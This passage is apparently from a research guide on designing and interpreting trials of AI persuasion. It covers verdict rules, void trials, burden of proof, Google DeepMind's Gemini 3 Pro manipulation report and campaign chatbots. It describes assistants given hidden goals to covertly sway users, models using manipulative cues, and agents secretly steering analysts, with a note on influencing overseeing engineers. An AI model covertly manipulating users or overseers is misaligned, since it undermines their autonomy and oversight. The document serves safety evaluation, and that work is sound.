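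If researchers will call an assistant safe only when all four outcomes fall below the threshold for a serious effect, they don't need to correct for multiple tests, because a single serious effect should block the verdict. But a harmless assistant may then fail by chance. If each outcome has a 90% chance of falling below the threshold and the outcomes are independent, all four will do so only 66% of the time.

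### Looking at the answers early

An interim look is an analysis of the outcome before the trial ends, usually with the option to stop. Testing at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end raises the chance of a false positive to about 8%. Researchers can prevent most of this increase with a much stricter threshold for the early look, such as a 99.9% interval.

With half the example trial's completers, the standard error would be 1.09 points and a 99.9% interval would extend 3.6 points either side of the estimate. Researchers could stop early only if the estimate was above 6.1 points or below −1.1. If the assistant had no effect, the trial would usually have to continue to the final analysis. Early stopping also tends to exaggerate the effect, because a trial is most likely to stop when the estimate is high by chance.

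An interim look at opinions would be of little use. If the researchers enrol everyone within a few weeks, all participants will have finished using the assistant long before anyone answers the 12-week survey. Stopping the trial at that point would save some survey fees but would not spare anyone the persuasion. The example trial therefore omits one, though the independent checks for distress continue.

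Recruiting more people because a result is unresolved also counts as an interim look. Researchers can plan the extension in advance, with suitably strict thresholds, or run a second trial and combine the two results using a method they have already chosen.

### When a trial is void

A trial of capability can't support a reassuring verdict if the model refused to persuade anyone, because someone else might find a prompt that gets past the refusals. GPT-5.2 mostly refused in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues.

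The researchers in the example trial won't declare that the effect falls short if any of these conditions (all illustrative) applies:

- fewer than half the participants in the hidden-goal or ordinary arm used the assistant in at least four of the six weeks;
- the hidden-goal assistant argued for its side in fewer than half of the conversations that gave it an opening;
- it argued with fewer than 20% of the people assigned to it;
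- the weekly overt conversations had no statistically significant effect on the index at the end of use.

The 20% figure comes from the 2.5-point margin. If only a fifth of the arm encountered the persuasion, the whole arm would average a 2.5-point shift only if those people shifted by an average of 12.5 points. AI achieved about that much immediately after an overt conversation in the 2026 experiments, but here the shift would have to last 12 weeks. The weekly overt conversations serve as the positive control.

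The data from a void result are still useful as a record of what happened when an operator gave this instruction to this assistant, but they can't establish that the assistant is incapable of more.

Researchers also need to guard against voiding a trial because they dislike its result. Someone outside the team should check usage and refusals from the logs before anyone links the opinion surveys to the arms. After the surveys are linked, only the overt comparison remains to be checked, and its rule is already in writing. If the hidden-goal effect exceeds the margin even though the logs show almost no persuasion, the researchers should look for a fault, such as differential attrition, before they announce a result.

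### Who bears the burden of proof

The three-way rule doesn't cover what should happen when a result is unresolved. A developer might argue that it can release a model until someone proves the model is harmful. A regulator might reply that the developer should first prove that any harm is below the margin.

The example trial will be unresolved 51% of the time if the true effect is four points, and just as often if it is one point. If the effect is four points, an unresolved trial would allow a seriously persuasive assistant to go on sale under the developer's rule. The regulator's rule would hold back the assistant after an unresolved trial even if its effect is one point, which is below the margin.

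Whether an unresolved result permits or blocks release also affects how well developers test their models. A trial with only 100 completers per arm will be unresolved about 83% of the time when the true effect is five points, twice the margin. If unresolved results permit release, the cheapest way to get approval is to run a trial too small to detect an effect. Blocking release gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger trial.

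That is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer, at least when it controls both the model and the testing budget. It is weaker if the restriction would have serious downsides or the harm is easy to reverse. Researchers who want to ban a useful product because of a half-point effect should have to show that an effect that small does damage.

An unresolved result also leaves options between release and refusal. A developer could limit what operators may put in a hidden prompt, monitor for covert persuasion and run a larger trial by a set date. These interim measures need an end date or a trigger for review; otherwise the verdict may stay "unresolved" permanently.

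### How Google decided on Gemini 3 Pro

The clearest published decision by a developer on manipulation is in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The efficacy test recruited 610 British adults through Prolific. The analysis included 421 who had talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them and given optional manipulative techniques, and 189 who had read flashcards. The researchers measured changes in opinion and asked participants to donate to a cause or sign a petition.

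Gemini 3 Pro differed significantly from the flashcards on most measures but didn't differ significantly from the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative cues more often than the earlier model, both when instructed to persuade and when only asked to help someone decide, but Google DeepMind saw no evidence that the extra cues made it more effective. The company concluded that the model had not reached the framework's critical level for harmful manipulation or come near the alert threshold, which is meant to flag a model that might reach that level before the next assessment.

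The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro adds little reassurance by itself. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, the difference between two shares near 50% would have a margin of error of nearly seven percentage points, so Gemini 3 Pro could have been noticeably more persuasive without the test detecting it. The decision therefore depends mainly on the alert threshold. But the report's account of the manipulation test doesn't give a number for that threshold, so outsiders can't apply the three-way rule.

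The test also lasted for one conversation, so it provides little evidence about weeks of use. Outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful answers. They did not test whether those answers changed anyone's mind.

Google's rule sets a stricter burden of proof than the developer's argument in the previous section. If the company can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it says so and applies safeguards accordingly. It has followed this rule for other risks. At first, it could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After further analysis, it concluded that the model had not.

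In cybersecurity tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, enough to cross the alert threshold. It then solved none of 13 more realistic ones from start to finish. Google DeepMind decided that the model had not reached the critical level but kept its safeguards in place. Persuasion could be tested similarly, with a short, cheap test to trigger the alert and a trial lasting weeks to determine whether the model had reached the critical level.

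When a model reaches a critical level, Google reviews a safety case before launch, according to Flynn and colleagues. A safety case is a detailed argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to a manageable level. In April 2026, Google also added "tracked" levels in certain areas to catch less extreme risks sooner. Researchers could likewise set two margins, a lower one that triggers monitoring and a higher one that triggers restrictions.

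Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists the April 2026 version of the framework but still names only Gemini 3 Pro under its safety reports. The company also summarises results in model cards, so decisions about later models may appear there in less detail. In nine studies, Akbulut and colleagues explain the methods behind the 2025 decision and extend them to finance, health and two more countries, but they do not set a numerical margin for the critical level.

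### The verdict table for the example trial

The researchers in the example trial publish this table before they enrol anyone. They also get the model's developer to commit in writing to blocking hidden instructions on public policy unless the verdict is "falls short". All details are illustrative.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Claim | A hidden instruction moves users' views by at least 2.5 points, measured 12 weeks after use ends |
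| Comparison | Hidden-goal assistant against ordinary assistant, with everyone analysed in the arm they were assigned to |
| Primary outcome | Four-item index of support for the assistant's side, from 0 to 100 |
| Estimate | Difference between arms at 12 weeks, adjusted for baseline answers, with an unrounded 95% interval |
| Exceeds the margin | The whole interval is above 2.5. The developer blocks hidden instructions on public policy |
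| Falls short of the margin | The whole interval is below 2.5 and no void condition applies. The developer may allow them, and the researchers report any effect or backlash that differs from zero |
| Unresolved | The interval includes or touches 2.5. The block stays while a larger trial runs, with a review after 12 months |
| Void | The interval is below 2.5, but usage, delivery or the overt check failed. The block stays, and the researchers fix the fault and repeat the trial |
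| Missing answers | If reweighting for dropout changes the verdict, the result is unresolved |
| Other outcomes | Tested in order after "exceeds": accuracy, certainty, petition. Otherwise exploratory |
| Early looks | None at opinions. Independent checks for distress can pause the trial at any time |
| Who applies the rule | An outside statistician, who receives the arms under coded names and learns which is which only after running the analysis |

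## What a result shows about ordinary use

With a verdict rule, the researchers in the example trial know what they can conclude about their own participants. But unlike a company's ordinary users, those participants agreed to use a particular assistant and answer surveys for money. An assistant that changes many views in a trial could therefore change very few outside it.

### The dispute

The argument for worrying about AI persuasion is that single conversations with AI have large effects and that AI outperforms expert persuaders. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) quotes David Rand, a senior author on the voter experiments in *Science* and *Nature*, as saying that about one in ten people in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, had switched when asked how they would vote if the election were that day. He added that voting intentions are not the same as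 votes.

Tadepalli replies that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use highly persuasive AI, so its effects should be visible outside studies, but he finds no evidence of them. Simon's explanation is that it is fairly easy to persuade someone who is already listening but much harder to get their attention. Researchers skip the harder step by paying people to talk to a chatbot. Kalla makes a similar argument from the small effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion.

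Linch, writing for the research group Forethought, places AI's persuasive ability between that of a median person and a median professional. This estimate is lower than the experiments suggest because Linch gives more weight to an overall impression of AI's effects in the world. Linch also counts grabbing attention and building relationships as persuasion. If AI gets better at those, getting people's attention may become less of an obstacle.

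The American midterms of November 2026 were an obvious place to look for AI influence outside a trial. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that sponsors spent over $187 million on close to 300 AI-generated advertisements, and that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew attention mostly from their own circles. Neither finding is much evidence about conversations, because an advertisement can't answer a voter's objections and the accounts barely found an audience. There was also no comparable election without AI advertisements, so a candidate who used them and lost by six points might otherwise have lost by seven.

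Hackenburg and colleagues could still detect AI's effect when they re-surveyed participants months later, so participants probably weren't just telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But that doesn't answer Simon's objection that the persuasion was real but the researchers had to pay for the attention. Hackenburg and colleagues largely accept this point, writing that 14-minute conversations would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey and that the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive it is.

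Kalla's result covers only one economic policy and one method, in which the chatbot had to wait for the topic to arise. Campaigns can start the conversation themselves by texting voters.

The two sides mostly agree about what happens once a conversation starts. They disagree about how often people will have one.

### Calculating influence on a population

A simple formula separates these questions:

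population influence = people reached × share who engage × effect per person who engages × share of the effect retained

If the effect is measured as the net share of people who switch sides, the answer is a number of people. Persuasion trials can estimate the last two terms, but estimates of the first two have to come from outside the laboratory.

The effect should be measured against the effect of what people would otherwise have encountered. If a chatbot moves someone by six points but replaces a leaflet that would have moved them by two, it has added only four. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how often AI persuasion displaces other persuasion.

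Human campaigners also struggle to get people's attention, so this limit isn't a reason to expect AI to do worse than they do. Simon cites an estimate by Chen, Kalla and colleagues that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But a low cost per voter doesn't guarantee a large total effect, because a campaign may run out of people willing to talk.

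### Campaigns that text voters

CBS News gives some of the few public figures on how many people engage with campaign chatbots. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 AI-written texts, and about 400 people had a back-and-forth conversation with the chatbot. The other figures come from Vector Political, a Democratic firm that runs these chatbots.

The last two rows of the table are hypothetical. They assume that one in 25 people who talk to the chatbot switch to its candidate, as in the American experiment, and that a third of them still support that candidate a month later. The one-third figure comes from Rand, who told AFP that about a third of the persuasive effect in the United States remained after a month.

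| | Parsi's campaign | Vector Political |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 23,000 | Over 3 million |
| Conversations | About 400 | Over 35,000 |
| Conversations per 100 texts | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| People who switch | 16 | 1,400 |
| Still switched after a month | About 5 | About 470 |

Five votes would rarely change an outcome, and 470 spread over many races would be too few to detect in the results. So chatbots could persuade quite well once people reply, even though Tadepalli did not find AI persuasion in ordinary use. That finding does suggest that their total influence has been small so far.

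The texting figures are rough. Vector may have texted some people several times, in which case a larger share of people replied. A partner at the firm says 10% to 20% of those who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. If so, some people will talk to a campaign chatbot without being paid, and for longer than the typical laboratory conversation. But an hour between someone's first and last text may include only a few minutes of attention, and the firm has an interest in making its product sound engaging.

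Campaigns use these conversations for more than persuasion. Parsi's team receives a transcript of each conversation and a score for how closely the voter agrees with him. He called many of the voters who disagreed with him most, and his campaign planned to follow up with human phone bankers. A trial that measured only the chatbot's direct effect would miss any votes won through those calls.

### Open conversations and hidden persuasion

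Kalla found that one overt conversation moved answers to a two-option policy question by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert persuasion moved them by one point. The covert figure is an average over everyone assigned to the covertly persuasive chatbot, so it reflects how often the topic came up. The overt figure comes from people whom the researchers assigned to a persuasive conversation, whereas an operator outside the trial could only invite its users to have one.

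If a share *a* of users accept, the two methods have the same total effect when

*a* × 21 = 1

so *a* = 1 / 21 ≈ 4.8%. With a million users, either method would produce a net change of 10,000 answers. If more than about 5% accepted, the overt conversations would have the larger effect.

This calculation assumes that:

- people who accept respond like the average participant in the trial;
- people who decline don't change their views, for example out of annoyance at the invitation;
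- both methods reach the same number of users;
- the same share of each effect lasts.

The weakest assumption is probably that people who accept the invitation respond like the average participant. Suppose an operator invites 1,000 people and 50 accept. If those 50 responded like the average participant, about ten answers would change on net. But if 40 of them already supported the policy, the AI could win over only the other ten, and even if 30% of those switched, only three answers would change. The net change could also be larger than ten if undecided people were especially keen to talk.

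Changing one assumption or figure at a time shows how fragile the 5% is.

| Change | Share who must accept |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| People who accept move half as far | 9.5% |
| 14% of the overt effect lasts, and all of the covert effect does | 34% |
| Hidden persuasion reaches five times as many people | 24% |
| Effects in SD (0.034 and 0.36) replace those on the two-option question | 9.4% |
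| The covert effect is at the top of its rough interval (0.12 SD) | 33% |

The 14% is the share of AI's effect that remained in the 2026 re-survey. If the covert effect is really zero, overt persuasion would have the larger effect at any acceptance rate above zero.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that showing people the chatbot's persuasive instructions roughly halved its effect. An honest invitation would have to state its purpose, so it could quite plausibly halve the overt effect.

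If 1.7% of people engaged, as with Parsi's texts, overt persuasion would move answers by about 0.36 percentage points per person contacted, a third of the covert effect. This supports Kalla's view that survey experiments overstate the risk. But users may be more willing to accept an invitation from an assistant they already use than to answer a text from a stranger. An operator can also ask more than once. If each person had an independent 1.7% chance of accepting each week, 13% would accept at least once in eight weeks. The true share would probably be lower, since many people would refuse every time.

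### Which results carry over to other settings

#### Other topics and domains

Kalla's covert effect might be larger on a topic that comes up more often. It is even less certain whether the result applies to other domains, such as health or shopping. In Google DeepMind's nine studies, success in one domain did not predict success in another. When Gemini had a goal but no instruction to manipulate, it clearly beat the information cards on finance but not on health. More persuasive health cards may explain part of that difference, but it is still a good reason to test each domain separately.

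Covert persuasion appears stronger when people have come to make a choice. In the book-shopping experiments of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, people using a chatbot that hid its intent were nearly twice as likely to choose a sponsored book as people using a search engine. Even when the researchers labelled the sponsored books and told participants that the chatbot would promote some products, 55.5% chose a sponsored book.

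People at work may be easier still to influence. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional analysts used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative. They made four decisions about method, such as which measure of productivity to use, each with two defensible options. A coin toss determined which option each analyst's agent would favour, but the analysts didn't know this. The agents had to argue convincingly without distorting the data, and to back down if the evidence supported the other option.

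The analysts chose their agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected from a coin toss if the agent had no influence. Those who already had a view changed it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, but in only 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 52% thought of the final recommendation as more their own than the AI's.

The effect on the final decision was less clear. When the agent recommended expanding the programme, 54% of analysts wanted to expand it, compared with 36% when the agent recommended against it. With 50 analysts, that 18-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 27 points.

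Anthropic deliberately strengthened the agents' leanings, and a technical choice between two reasonable options is probably easier to influence than a political opinion. But getting the analysts' attention was hardly an obstacle, because they had to make these decisions and were already working with the agent. The small effect on political views that Kalla found therefore provides little reassurance about a model that tries to influence the engineers who oversee it.

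Ordinary use can differ from a trial in the outcome that matters as well as in the domain. Given the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, researchers can't assume that the prompt that changes opinions most will also win the most votes or donations.

#### Other models, voices and relationships

A newer model may be better at identifying chances to bring up a policy, so a reassuring result for one model may not apply to its successor. A cheap test of how often each new model takes such chances would show when researchers need to repeat the full trial.

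Voice might not make AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that political messages are only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and that adding attentive, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations did not increase persuasion. Speech would also slow the AI down. At about 150 words a minute, a typical 294-word reply in the 2026 experiments would take two minutes to say, and limiting the AI to human speed and length removed its lead over coached debaters. But a pleasant voice might keep people talking longer.

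Someone who has relied on an assistant for a year may trust it more than a new chatbot, or may have seen it make enough mistakes to trust it less. AI also has to compete with people's friends and doctors, who may be more persuasive than the strangers in the 2026 experiments.

*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) criticises researchers for treating persuasion as a short-term change in attitude in response to a uniform stimulus. It argues that persuasion also depends on what people believe about the AI, such as how it works and whose interests it serves. In transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy experiments, some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker."

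The average effect in a randomised trial remains valid even though every conversation is different, but it is harder to apply elsewhere because people in another country, or in two years' time, may have different ideas about AI. The transcripts can't show that seeing the chatbot as naive made people resist it, since people who had already decided to resist may have been looking for a reason. Researchers can ask what participants believe about AI before assigning them to arms, then test whether the effect differs with those beliefs. Wardle and colleagues also count changes in how people look for information as persuasion. A long trial could measure this by recording whether participants check the assistant's claims less often over the weeks.

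#### Competing persuaders

Most of these experiments have only one persuader. In an election, a rival campaign can use the same model, and the two effects may partly cancel out. They may not cancel if one side reaches more people or speaks to them last. Researchers could randomly assign participants to hear one side, the other, both or neither, and vary the order for those who hear both.

### Studies closer to ordinary use

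#### Randomised invitations

Researchers can measure acceptance instead of guessing at it by inviting a random half of a large sample to talk to an AI about a policy, without paying anyone to accept. They later survey the whole sample. The difference between the two halves' answers is the effect of the invitation, including any annoyance it causes.

Suppose 5% of those invited accept and their views move by nine points, which is about Kalla's overt effect if answers have an SD of 25. The average shift among everyone invited would be 0.45 points. Detecting that shift with 90% power would take about 23,000 people per arm, using the example trial's formula and assuming a correlation of 0.8 between first and final answers.

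A smaller trial could invite everyone and randomise only those who accept. Half would have the persuasive conversation and half would talk about something else. Detecting a nine-point effect would take about 60 people per arm, or 2,400 invitations at a 5% acceptance rate. Both groups must receive the same invitation, so it can't promise a conversation about a particular policy. This design measures how many people accept and how the conversation affects them, but not how the invitation affects people who decline.

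#### Tests in deployed products

A company could randomly change one setting for some of its users, such as whether the assistant remembers past conversations, and survey them afterwards. This design would come closest to ordinary use because people would use their own accounts for their own purposes. But outsiders would depend on the company to run the test and to publish the results even if they were unwelcome.

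Consent is the main obstacle to testing persuasion in ordinary use. Jaidka and Ahmed report that Reddit's chief legal officer called the University of Zurich's undisclosed experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". A company can ask users in advance to join a study of how its assistant affects opinions, although those who agree may differ from those who don't. It could also test a change meant to reduce influence, such as telling the assistant to present both sides of a policy question. That would be easier to justify than adding a hidden goal, and the difference between arms would show how much influence the instruction removed.

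#### Linked behavioural records

With participants' permission, researchers can match survey answers to records of what people did. In the United States, public records show whether someone voted, though not for whom. A charity can record donations, and a campaign can record who signed up to volunteer. These records don't depend on people's memory or honesty, and researchers can collect them even for participants who ignore the final survey.

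The drawback is that few people may act. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a study of social media comments that doesn't involve AI, paired a Facebook field experiment with a survey experiment. The researchers had planned to analyse newsletter sign-ups recorded on an organisation's website, but there were too few, so they reported clicks on the link instead. Clicks are more common, but they are weaker evidence that anyone changed their behaviour. A trial would need about 5,100 people per arm to detect a rise in sign-ups from 2% to 3% with 90% power.

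### From the example trial to an operator's users

The example trial (invented, with illustrative numbers) measures three of the formula's four terms together, leaving out only the number of people reached. Twelve weeks after use ends, it compares everyone assigned to each assistant, so its estimate reflects engagement, the effect on those who engaged and how much of that effect lasted.

Participants may use the assistant more than an operator's users would, because they get a reminder after a week without using it. Suppose the trial estimates an effect of 4.5 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 6.0, all of it above the margin of 2.5. If ordinary users gave the assistant half as many chances to persuade them, and the effect fell in proportion, their views would shift by only 2.25 points, which is below the margin. The warning in the consent form could have the opposite effect and make the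 trial underestimate persuasion in ordinary use.

The researchers can check the amount of use by comparing the number of openings per participant with the operator's own logs, if the operator will share them. They publish that number with the trial's result so that anyone considering a different product can judge whether its users would give the assistant as many chances to persuade them.
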